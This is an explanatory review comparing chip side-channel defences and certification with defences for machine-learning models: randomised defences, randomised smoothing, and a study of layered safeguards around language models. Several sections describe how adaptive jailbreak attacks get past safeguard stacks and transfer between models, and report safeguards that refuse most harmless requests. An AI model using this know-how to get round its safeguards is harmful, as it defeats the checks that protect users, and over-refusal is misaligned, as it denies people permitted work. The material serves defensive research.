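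Recovering from a theft is also harder for a model than for a cipher key. Many cryptographic systems change their keys regularly, which limits how many traces an attacker can collect for any one key. Dubey and colleagues note that models have no such mechanism. A new cipher key also makes the old one useless for future messages. The owner of a stolen model can train a new one, but *Post-breach Recovery* (2022) warns that adversarial examples made on one model often fool another that does the same task. Making the new model more different from the old one reduces the problem.

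### A test for leaks

Chip evaluators can look for a leak without having to exploit it. In the usual test, they run the device many times on one fixed input and many times on random inputs, and compare the average measurements. Breier, Jap and colleagues (2023), in *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks*, give the formula, which for n runs of each kind is

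t = (x̄ − ȳ) / √(σₓ²/n + σᵧ²/n).

Here x̄ and ȳ are the two averages, and σₓ² and σᵧ² are the variances. If t is above 4.5 or below −4.5, the evaluator concludes that the measurements depend on the data. Without a leak, such a value would occur by chance about seven times in a million.

Suppose the two averages differ by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 1,000 traces of each kind, t is about 2.2 and the device passes, but with 5,000 of each, t is 5 and it fails. A pass is therefore only meaningful if the number of traces is also given.

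Breier and colleagues applied the test to the time a microcontroller takes to compute a neuron's activation function, the final step that turns the neuron's total into an output. The timing can reveal which function the network uses. The device failed the test at first and passed after they added random delays, which lengthened the computation of a large neuron by 2.8% to 11%.

Testing a whole network for leaks takes far longer than testing a cipher. Each run of the BoMaNet chip lasted about 122 milliseconds and gave 15 million measurements. Recording 2 million of these traces took a week and filled 28 terabytes, and calculating one set of t values took three more days. *BoMaNet* estimates that recording 100 million traces, as evaluators have done for AES, would take about a year. If the 15 million points in each trace were independent, chance alone would push t past the 4.5 threshold about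 a hundred times, so a single crossing is weak evidence of a leak.

The test also does not show whether an attack is possible. The BoMaNet chip crossed the threshold at the start of each run because it was loading the image, which was not the secret. A group of 32 masked gates from the chip passed the first-order test but leaked clearly in a second-order test with 500,000 traces.

Even so, developers of model defences would gain a lot from something similar. Unless a defence has a mathematical guarantee, they generally discover a weakness only when someone finds an input that exploits it. A failed attack may therefore mean either that the defence is strong or that the search was poor.

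### Evaluators who know the design

Hardware researchers have the same problem when they rely on attacks alone. In *How to Fool a Black Box Machine Learning Based Side-Channel Security Evaluation*, Bertrand, Bronchain and colleagues designed a chip that runs two encryptions at once. One is masked and uses the real key, while the other is unprotected and uses a decoy key. The two keys differ by a value unique to each device.

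An evaluator who trained a machine learning model on one device and tested it on another recovered a false key, because the model had learned from the much stronger decoy signal. In the simulations, a simple statistical attack designed for masked chips found the real key. Training on ten devices improved the machine learning results but was still not enough. Bertrand and colleagues accept that few real chips would be built like this, but they argue from the example that a black-box test can pass a chip that an informed attacker would break. A defence with gradient masking passes weak tests for much the same reason, because the attack follows a misleading signal.

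Certification laboratories therefore get the full design. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard that more than thirty countries recognise, the vendor gives an accredited laboratory the product and detailed documents. The laboratory looks for weaknesses in the design and code, then attacks the product, typically for a few months. A certification body reviews the laboratory's report and can demand more tests before it issues a certificate.

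According to Yuce and colleagues, the laboratory rates each successful attack by the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the product it required, how many samples the attacker used, and whether the attacker could configure the target. The product qualifies if the attacks were difficult enough. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) explains that the rules for smart cards also require separate ratings for the work of discovering an attack and the work of repeating it on another card. The distinction matters because an attack that takes a year to develop might take only five minutes to repeat.

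The system has well-known faults. It is slow and expensive, and changing a certified product invalidates its certificate. Yuce and colleagues warn that vendors may therefore hesitate to fix weaknesses. Analysts in the car industry have found that effort ratings are inconsistent, particularly for how long an attacker has access to the target. *SoK* (2026), by an experienced Common Criteria evaluator, describes a wide gap between products that are "conformant on paper" and products that are secure in use.

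### What tests of models still lack

Machine learning researchers have had similar advice since at least 2019, when Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published guidance on evaluating adversarial robustness. They advised developers to state exactly which attacker a defence should stop, and then to attack the defence with methods designed for it. They also encouraged developers to publish their code and models so that others can check the result.

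Many developers of language-model defences have not followed this advice. Nasr and colleagues found that it had become common to test defences against a fixed set of published jailbreaks that had worked on some earlier model. They also object to tests that give the attacker little computing power, and point out that people regularly invent new jailbreaks that automated searches miss.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a stricter procedure for testing defences for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. These defences check an agent's actions from outside the model, for example by applying fixed rules about what the agent may do. The attacker knows the rules and adapts to them. The proposed tests include 97 tasks and 629 security cases from an existing benchmark. Evaluators record how often attacks succeed, how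 much useful work the agent still completes, how often it asks a person for approval, and how much computation the checks need. Approval requests matter because an attacker may try to trick the person instead of the model. The paper warns that the defences' reported scores "are not measuring security" if these defences fail as earlier ones did.

Such a procedure covers the informed attacker but does not provide a common scale of effort. A success rate of 5% after 80 attempts doesn't show how much skill or computing power went into preparing them. It also doesn't separate the effort of finding an attack from the effort of repeating it, whereas the smart-card rules do. This distinction matters particularly for jailbreaks, since finding one may take an expert weeks, but anyone can copy it once it is public.

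*RMF* (2024) tried to measure both the damage and the attacker's effort for attacks that corrupt a network's training data. According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, Schröder and Breier made such a measurement and concluded that a single value cannot express the effort. Several separate ratings would still be more informative than a success rate alone, but they would need frequent updating because developers change models and filters much more often than manufacturers change a smart card.

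## Whether randomness can protect a decision as it protects a key

In masking, fresh random numbers keep each share independent of the key and cancel out before the output, so the ciphertext is still exact. People who expect layered defences to carry over to machine learning hope that randomness can protect models in a similar way, by forcing an attacker to prepare an input for a target that keeps changing. Critics reply that the attacker only needs an input that the model gets wrong most of the time.

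A model's defender wants to protect the output itself. If the randomness cancels before the output, as it does in a masked neural network, every adversarial example still works. If it doesn't cancel, it may correct the answer to an adversarial example but may also spoil the answer to an ordinary one. A randomised defence is useful only if it changes wrong answers much more often than right ones.

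### Noise in the input or in the network

The simplest randomised defence adds a little noise to an image before classifying it, in the hope of disrupting the attacker's carefully chosen change while leaving the picture recognisable. Another adds noise inside the network, for instance by slightly altering its weights.

Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, compared four randomised defences. The first three added noise to the input, to the weights, or to both. The fourth, their own, made up to 127 copies of the network, randomly altered the weights of each, and took a vote. They started with 50,000 ImageNet photographs, kept the 35,104 that VGG19, a large network, classified correctly, and made adversarial examples from these with six attacks.

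The researchers were surprised that plain input noise did best overall. A vote among many altered copies was about as accurate but needed more computation. At the noise level that gave the most protection, the network still classified about 94% of the ordinary images correctly. Without any defence it would have classified all of them correctly, because the researchers had discarded the images that VGG19 got wrong.

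They also simulated 128 installations of each defence, as if the same app were running on 128 phones with different random numbers. As they counted more installations, fewer adversarial images fooled all or nearly all of them. For some attacks the number of such images did not fall to zero, and they expect some images to be "quite immune" to this kind of randomness.

The attacker in this test knew the network's weights but prepared every example against the network without the noise. Several of the attacks look for the smallest change that works, so their examples probably lie just beyond the boundary between two labels, where a little noise can easily push them back. An adaptive attacker would make a slightly larger change. The results are therefore an optimistic estimate of how well the noise protects the network, and some images still fooled it.

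### Choosing a model at random

A moving-target defence keeps several systems and switches between them unpredictably. *MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) applied the idea to image classifiers. For each image, the system picks one network at random from a set. The attacker knows the whole set but not which network will be picked.

The experiment on handwritten digits used three networks of different designs and one attack prepared against each. The table shows the percentage of altered digits that fooled each network. The last two rows are averages, weighted by how often the system picks each network.

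| Network classifying the digit | Attack on the convolutional network | Attack on the perceptron | Attack on the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 88 | 52 | 25 |
| Perceptron | 64 | 98 | 62 |
| Recurrent | 64 | 76 | 90 |
| Each picked equally often | 72 | 75 | 59 |
| MTDeep's choice | 71 | 71 | 71 |

MTDeep treats the choice of network as a game in which the attacker learns how often the defender uses each one and responds with the most effective attack. The defender's best strategy is to use the recurrent network about two-thirds of the time and the perceptron 6% of the time, which makes all three attacks equally effective. This is better than using any one network, but the attacks still fool the system on 71% of the digits.

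Choosing among networks at random gives limited protection because the networks share many weaknesses. Sengupta and colleagues measure how much the weaknesses differ with a score called differential immunity, which would be 1 if every attack always fooled one network and never fooled another. Their three digit-recognition networks scored 0.29, and six well-known ImageNet networks scored 0.34. Random choice still helped considerably on ImageNet. Each network alone classified between 6% and 22% of the images correctly under its most damaging attack, while MTDeep, which chooses among the networks at random, classified 42% correctly.

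Picking every network equally often can be worse than not randomising at all. After adversarial training, the convolutional network was wrong on at most 20% of the attacked digits, while an equal mixture of the three networks was wrong on about 23% under the strongest attack, because the mixture still used the weaker networks. That attack was tried on only 20 digits, so the difference means little, but the reason for it applies generally. MTDeep's weighted choice avoids the problem because it can give all the weight to the best single network.

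The attacker in these tests had one attack for each network and never searched for a change that would fool all of them at once. An adaptive attacker would look for such a change, and the low immunity scores suggest that one often exists.

### A detector that makes random errors

In *Stochastic-HMDs*, Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh (2021) took their randomness from the chip itself. They worked on malware detectors that run on a processor and classify a program by the instructions it executes. A circuit needs a certain voltage to finish each calculation in time. If the voltage drops but the clock speed stays the same, some results are wrong. Which ones are wrong depends on the numbers being processed, the previous results and the temperature. A neural network can tolerate a fair number of such errors, and the lower voltage also saves power.

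An attacker who sees only the detector's verdicts would train a copy of it, then alter malware until the copy accepts it. Against the ordinary detector, the copy agreed with the original on 99% of programs, and slightly altering malware reduced its detection rate from about 92% to about 24%. When one in ten of the detector's calculations contained an error, the best copy agreed on only 76% of programs, or 86% if the attacker had the detector's own training data. The errors lowered the detector's accuracy on ordinary programs by only about two percentage points.

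As the error rate rose, however, malware that fooled the copy got past the real detector more often, because the detector became worse at recognising malware of any kind. Islam and colleagues consider error rates above 20% impractical. They report that at low rates the detector still caught more than 94% of the altered malware.

These results come from simulated errors. On a real Intel processor, the lowest voltage Islam and colleagues list produced one wrong multiplication in 100,000, far fewer than one in ten, and they warn that lowering the voltage too far crashes the system. A chip designer would also recognise the method as fault injection, and other researchers had already used the same voltage controls to undermine a processor's security. Islam and colleagues left out error detection because it would remove the randomness they rely on, so redundancy and this defence can't protect the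 same computation.

A theorem by Vorobeychik and Li limits how much randomness can protect any accurate detector. Suppose every random version of a detector is wrong on at most 5% of programs. Any two versions then disagree on at most 10%, because at least one must be wrong wherever they disagree. An attacker who copies one version therefore has a copy that agrees with each of the others on at least 90% of programs. To be much harder to copy, the detector would have to be wrong more often.

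### Mistakes that most random draws share

The same reasoning applies to single inputs. For an input x, let q(x) be the share of random draws in which the model gives the right answer. Although each answer is random, q(x) is fixed, and the attacker must find an altered input x′ with a low q(x′).

If the system answers from a single draw, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − q(x′), and the attacker can send the same input again. If the model gets an input right 90% of the time, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one wrong answer. The defender can prevent this by taking a vote over several draws, but the vote makes the most common answer even more likely, whether it is right or wrong. A majority of 11 draws is right 92% of the time if 70% of draws are right, but only 8% of the time if 30% are. With enough draws, the vote is practically a fixed classifier and has its own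 adversarial examples.

An attacker with a copy of the system can estimate q by running it many times, just as an eavesdropper averages traces to remove the noise that hiding adds. In both cases, more noise makes the attack take more work but doesn't remove the weakness. Athalye and colleagues used this kind of averaging to break several randomised defences in 2018.

Averaging does not defeat masking because each share has the same average whatever the key is. No useful classifier can have this property, because its answers must depend on the picture in most random draws for it to classify ordinary pictures correctly. An attacker can find whatever most draws have in common by averaging over them.

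### Randomised smoothing

A vote over noisy copies is nearly a fixed classifier, so its behaviour can be calculated, and for one kind of change this leads to a proof. Lécuyer and colleagues proposed this method, called randomised smoothing, as a defence with a guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the strongest guarantee possible for it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. That guarantee is the closest equivalent model developers have to a security proof for masking.

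Take any classifier f, and add to every colour value of an image x an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g gives the label that f is most likely to give to the noisy image:

g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + noise) = c) is largest.

Let pA be the probability of the most likely label and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g gives the same label to every image whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

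R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a normally distributed number falls with probability p. For p = 0.9 it is about 1.28, and for p = 0.1 it is about −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and f labels the noisy image "cat" 90% of the time and "dog" the other 10%, then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

With colour values from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.64 lets an attacker change one value by 163 steps out of 255, or a thousand values by 5 steps each. The noise moves an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels a distance of about 194, roughly 300 times as far. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random change drowns out the small deliberate one.

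The proof covers every classifier that would label the noisy image "cat" 90% of the time. The one an attacker could mislead most easily has a flat boundary between "cat" and "dog", at right angles to the attacker's change. Even for this classifier, the probability of "cat" falls only gradually as the change grows.

| Size of the attacker's change | Lowest possible probability of "cat" |
|---|---|
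| 0 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 81% |
| 0.4 | 68% |
| 0.6 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 38% |

At 0.64 the probability reaches 50%, and the guarantee ends. Extending it would require knowing more about f, because the worst-case classifier changes its answer there.

Like the proofs for masking, this one assumes nothing about how the attacker works. It limits only how far the attacker can move the image, just as masking proofs limit only how many wires the attacker can read. The attacker may know the network and the method, provided the noise is freshly drawn after the attacker has chosen the image. Smoothing has no equivalent of masking's noise amplification, in which each extra share can multiply an eavesdropper's work. Doubling σ at best doubles R, and usually achieves less because f classifies noisier images less reliably.

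### What the guarantee costs

The table gives Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, using the best noise level for each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and whose label is guaranteed not to change within that radius.

| Radius | Noise level σ | Accuracy on ordinary images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
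| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

The probabilities pA and pB have to be estimated by running the network on many noisy copies of the image. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which took 110 seconds, and tested only 500 ImageNet photographs. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Classifying an image without calculating a radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the system declined to answer for 12% of the images because the vote was too close.

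An attacker can also deliberately cause such refusals by changing the input so that the two leading labels are almost tied. Refusing to answer is usually acceptable for a cryptographic chip, but often not for a car that has to read a road sign.

### What the guarantee covers

A certificate shows that the label would stay the same within a certain distance of the image, but not that the label is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, point out that an adversarial example can itself receive a certificate, since the system is given only the altered image, not the original. They give the example of a classifier that assigns one label a probability of 0.75 whatever the image, which would certify every image and be useless. This does little harm in a benchmark test, where researchers know the right labels, but a deployed system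 has no right labels to check against.

They also object that current certificates are often too small to rule out changes that nobody would notice. Changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 photograph by one step out of 255 moves it by about 1.5, more than twice the certified distance of 0.64 in the worked example. A certificate for Euclidean distance also guarantees little about rotated or shifted pictures. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists work that extends smoothing to rotation, translation and similar operations, but a few numbers describe each of these changes exactly.

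Cullen and colleagues fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protection, and describe certification research as still far from practical use. They consider the counterargument that a partial guarantee is better than none, and accept that it is partly true. The counterargument probably holds well for a system whose attackers really can make only small changes.

### Smoothing in 2025 and 2026

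Researchers have since made smoothing more accurate, mainly by removing the noise before classification. The system adds noise to the image, a separate network estimates the clean image, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The proof still holds because it makes no assumptions about f, which can include the cleaning step. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) found that the cleaning network makes errors in estimating the noise, so the classifier receives slightly unnatural images. Training the classifier on the worst of these errors improved certified accuracy on digits, small photographs and ImageNet.

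Another limitation is that low noise works best for small radii and high noise for large ones. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses one smoothed network to choose the noise level for each image and a second to classify it. On ImageNet this improved results by 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, with about 60% more computation than standard smoothing. The proof also derives the guarantee for the combined defence from the guarantees of its parts, which is rare. The combined certified radius is the smaller of the two radii, and the chances of a false certificate add up. The combined defence therefore keeps a guarantee, but its parts don't multiply each other's strength as shares do in masking.

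Computing time is falling too. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification almost ten times faster by calculating much of the noise's effect instead of sampling it.

A guarantee does not require noise. A developer can build a network whose output provably can't change faster than its input, so a clear lead for one label guarantees that the label stays the same within some distance of the image. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach up to two billion parameters and certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network of this kind. Smoothing had already reached 37% in 2019. But certificates without noise are never wrong by chance, and they don't need the thousands of runs per image that have kept most tests of smoothing to 1,000 images or fewer. Hu and colleagues argue that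 even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high where security is critical.

### Changes of meaning in text

The certificates published so far for language models are measured in changes to the wording. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) calls its method "Certified Semantic Smoothing". The method randomly removes some tokens (words or word fragments) from copies of a prompt, then runs the model on those copies. Its certificate covers any attacker who replaces up to a certain number of tokens in the part of the prompt that carries the content, assuming the rest stays fixed. *AdaptDel* (2025) cites similar work on edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions.

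The number of edits between two sentences is a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. Adding the word "not" is a single edit that reverses a sentence's meaning, and a paraphrase can replace nearly every word of a request without changing what is requested. NIST's example of a term drawn in keyboard characters would also be many edits away from the plain request, however the edits are counted.

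SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a vote on the model's responses. Its guarantee, given in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), assumes that the attacker's added text stops working once enough of its characters have changed. That is plausible for gibberish found by a computer search. But a persuasive argument in plain English usually still works with a few typing errors, so the assumption fails for many jailbreaks that people write by hand.

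Smoothing is also harder to apply to text. *CluCERT* (2025) describes its use there as limited and earlier methods as inefficient, because they run a large language model repeatedly. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) avoids the problem of wording by certifying a detector against small changes to numerical measurements of network traffic. In its tests, the detector withstood attacks prepared on another model at least as well as the certificates guaranteed, and sometimes much better.

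Developers can still test whether a safeguard treats paraphrases alike. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) has a language model rephrase answers, uses another model to discard versions that changed the meaning, and trains a filter to give the remaining ones similar safety scores. This may well make the filter more consistent, but the training covers only the paraphrases that the first model wrote and the second accepted.

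Randomness can provably protect a decision when the attacker's change is small by an agreed measure, as with small changes to an image. Nobody appears to have published a comparable guarantee for changes of meaning. Such a proof would first need a measure of how far apart two requests are in meaning, and every such measure now in use relies on human judgement or on another model that an attacker could try to fool.

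## Whether the layers fail separately

A vote among random versions of one model fails when most of them make the same mistake. Layers that work in different ways may do better, but only if the second layer usually stops the inputs that get past the first.

Repeating a computation on a chip helps because a physical fault usually affects only one copy at one moment. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that hardware parts wear out independently, so spare parts add a lot of reliability, but that the same doesn't automatically follow for software, where the faults are in the design. Two identical copies of a classifier make the same mistake when given the same adversarial image.

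A developer needs layers that fail on different inputs. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but once in ten times if they always failed on the same occasions. They compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended and tentatively concluded that many of them would fail under the same conditions. Their analysis was theoretical, but researchers have measured whether failures coincide in ordinary software and in the safeguards around language models.

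### Programs written by different people

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and follows the majority. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 ran two versions, compared their outputs, and disconnected if the outputs differed too much. The expected gain in reliability depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

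Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities, instructed not to discuss the work with one another, each wrote a program to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million random test cases and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

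Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 of the test cases, and eight failed together in two cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in only about 126 cases.

About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, each program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to calculate the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but more than one student remembered only one of these cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed in all 37 of those cases. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all occurred at both universities, so they did not come from one teacher or one group of friends. Some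 parts of the problem were probably harder than others, and the students gave similar answers when asked which.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They used the same specification with five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 that independence predicts. Many of the programs contained the same geometric error. The specification refers to the smallest circle that contains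 three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. These averages slightly overstate the benefit, because one very bad program accounts for more than half of the first figure and the other two members of a group can easily outvote it. The share that never failed rose from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups.

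Both experiments used random test cases. In the second, about one test in 2,300 made several programs fail, but an attacker who found one such case could use it every time.

### How correlation reduces the benefit of a layer

Suppose that a share p₁ of attacks gets past the first layer and a share p₂ gets past the second, when both layers receive the same inputs. The share that gets past both is the residual attack success:

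p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail on the same inputs. If each layer alone misses 10% of attacks, the square root is 0.09, so with a correlation of 0.6, the share of attacks that both layers miss is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4%.

| Correlation ρ | Attacks that get past both layers | Share of the first layer's misses that the second stops |
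|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

With a correlation of 0.6, more than six times as many attacks succeed as would if the layers failed independently. But the second layer still stops over a third of the attacks that get past the first. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), which applies this formula to language models, explains that positive correlation reduces the benefit of another layer without removing it. A second layer helps as long as it stops any of the attacks that the first lets through.

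The correlation is hard to interpret without the failure rates. Suppose the first layer misses 10% of attacks, and the second misses 50%, including all of those that the first misses. The second layer then adds nothing, although ρ is only 0.33. The correlation can also be negative, if the second layer is better at stopping the attacks that the first misses than at stopping the rest. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, the lowest possible correlation is −0.11, which occurs when no attack gets past both.

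Layers can fail together even if they have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder for all of them. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee worked out the theory for software in the 1980s. Suppose that two layers always stop the easier half of harmful requests, and that each independently misses one in five of the harder half. Each layer then misses 10% of all harmful requests. One in 25 of the harder requests gets past both layers, which is 2% of all harmful requests, twice the 1% that multiplying the two average miss rates would give.

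Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes this as an equation. If b(x) and t(x) are the chances that each layer fails on an input x, then

average of b(x)t(x) = (average of b) × (average of t) + covariance of b and t.

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other. Ghanem discusses AI models that check software written by other models. He argues that models trained on similar data learn to treat the same things as normal, so the checker tends to miss the mistakes that the model writing the code tends to make. The fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that they fail independently, because both companies may have trained on much of the same public text and code.

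### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer for 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The study also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so replacing a weak guard with a more accurate one may make the guards' errors more alike.

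Voting can't correct mistakes that most of the voters share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

Nobody had designed those questions to mislead the models, but adversarial examples often fool several models too, as He and colleagues found with their three detectors. In *Strength in Numbers* (2018), Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues made adversarial photographs using two networks and tried them on others. The photographs reduced accuracy to 27% for an ordinary network and to 22% for a pair of networks whose outputs were averaged.

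They also attacked each system directly, with full access to it. The table gives the accuracy that remained after a long attack.

| System | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 4% |
| Two ordinary networks | 2% |
| One adversarially trained network | 44% |
| One adversarially trained network, about twice as large | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained separately | 47% |
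| Two networks, adversarially trained together | 52% |

Adding a second ordinary network gave no protection. It had seemed to help after a shorter attack, when the pair was 30% accurate and the single network 1%, so stopping the test early would have led to the wrong conclusion. Two separately trained networks did no better than one large one. The pair did best when Grefenstette and colleagues attacked it as a single system during training, so that both networks learned from inputs that fooled the combination.

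Jailbreaks also carry over between language models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which prompts made for two freely available models succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% on Claude-1 and GPT-4. Those models are several generations old. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) attributes the effect to similarities in how models represent text internally. If this is right, a guard that is itself a language model may share some weaknesses with the model it guards.

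### Seven safeguards tested together

Developers often justify a safeguard stack by saying that different safeguards will miss different attacks. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, nobody had measured whether this was true for any pair of safeguards before their August 2026 study. Luo and Han had tested combinations, but with known jailbreaks and without measuring how far the guards' failures overlapped.

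Alotaibi and Ahmed added seven safeguards to Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model that is fairly easy to jailbreak. They later repeated the work with Llama 2, a model of the same size that refuses much more readily. They used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and an adaptive attacker. Each attack success figure below comes from three runs, or 300 attempts. The last column gives the share of 100 harmless requests that went unanswered.

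| Safeguard on Vicuna | How it works | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks improbable text | 72% | 8% |
| Anomaly filter | Blocks text with unusual surface features | 74% | 8% |
| Early probe | Reads the model's internal activity at an early stage | 75% | 15% |
| Middle probe | Reads it at a middle stage | 73% | 26% |
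| Refusal prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 39% |
| Perturbation vote | Alters copies of the prompt and takes a vote on the answers | 65% | 20% |
| Guard model | Uses a separate model to check requests and answers | 3% | 26% |

The guard model stopped nearly everything, and the perturbation vote helped a little. The other five layers made no clear difference, though some of them work against cruder attacks. For example, the likelihood filter blocked every prompt that contained a particular string of gibberish, but none of the prompts written in fluent English.

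The study measures joint failure in three ways, because "the layers fail together" can mean different things. For example, an attacker may be able to get the same harmful answer past each of two safeguards, but only with a different prompt for each, so neither prompt would work if both safeguards were in place.

For the first measure, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard separately and checked whether the same requests succeeded. Excluding the guard model, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These correlations don't clearly show that the safeguards share weaknesses, because some requests are easier to get answered than others even with no safeguard. Pairs of attack runs on Vicuna without safeguards had an average correlation of 0.62. The highest correlation between safeguards was only 0.026 above this baseline, which itself varied by 0.094 between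 pairs of runs.

The average correlation between the safeguards' failures fell from 0.59 to 0.17 after adjusting for how easily each request succeeded without a safeguard. The experiment therefore could not show that any two safeguards failed together because of how they work, though this does not mean they are independent. Without the baseline, a reader could easily have taken the raw figures as evidence that the designs share a flaw.

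The second measure tests every safeguard on the same prompts, as the formula for the residual requires. The likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of exactly 1 on 800 attack prompts because neither blocked any of them. The anomaly filter blocked 7, the middle probe 30 and the guard model 786. Two layers that block nothing will always seem to fail together, whatever their designs. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend testing the unprotected model on the same prompts to see whether each layer has any effect.

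The third measure came from attacking the complete stack, which let through 2.3% of attacks. This was close to the 3% for the guard model alone, and there were too few successes to tell whether the other six layers had helped. Without the guard model, those six let through 57%. The best of them let through 65% by itself, so stacking them helped somewhat, but multiplying their six attack success rates, as though the layers were independent, would have given only 14%.

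Alotaibi and Ahmed made a more careful prediction by counting the requests that had succeeded against all six safeguards in separate attacks. Their prediction, 47%, was ten percentage points too low. They attribute the difference to interactions between the layers, but chance may explain much of it. By the formula, if two runs each succeed on 74% of requests and their results have a correlation of 0.62, only about 67% of requests succeed in both. Combining separate runs therefore lowers the predicted success rate even if the safeguards do nothing.

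Chance is a much less likely explanation for the false refusals. The complete stack was predicted to refuse 60% of the harmless requests, the share that at least one of the seven safeguards refused alone. It refused 83% in all three runs. It refused 23 requests that no safeguard had refused alone. The refusal prompt and the perturbation vote both change how the model answers, and together they produced refusals that neither produced separately. The stack answered only two of another 400 harmless requests, which were chosen because models tend to refuse them.

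The layers ranked differently against a second kind of attack, which made about a thirtieth as many attempts and succeeded 22% of the time on the unprotected model. The guard model, which had looked almost perfect against the first attack, reduced that rate only to 19%. The refusal prompt, which had done nothing against the first attack, reduced it from 22% to 7%. Choosing a single layer from the first test would therefore have meant discarding the one that worked best against the second attack.

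On Llama 2, the first attack succeeded only 15% of the time without safeguards, too rarely to give reliable correlations. The full stack stopped all 300 attacks, but it also refused every harmless request in both sets. Llama 2 alone refused half of the first set. The middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 attack prompts, but almost none of those would have succeeded without it, so a high blocking rate can overstate a layer's usefulness.

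Both models date from 2023, and the study covers only attacks made in a single message. Another language model graded whether each answer was harmful, and its grade changed in 4.7% of cases when it graded the same answer again. One of the researchers graded 618 answers, most of them difficult cases, without seeing the model's grades, and counted 494 successful attacks, compared with 402 in the model's grades. Using the human grades did not change the conclusion about the pairs.

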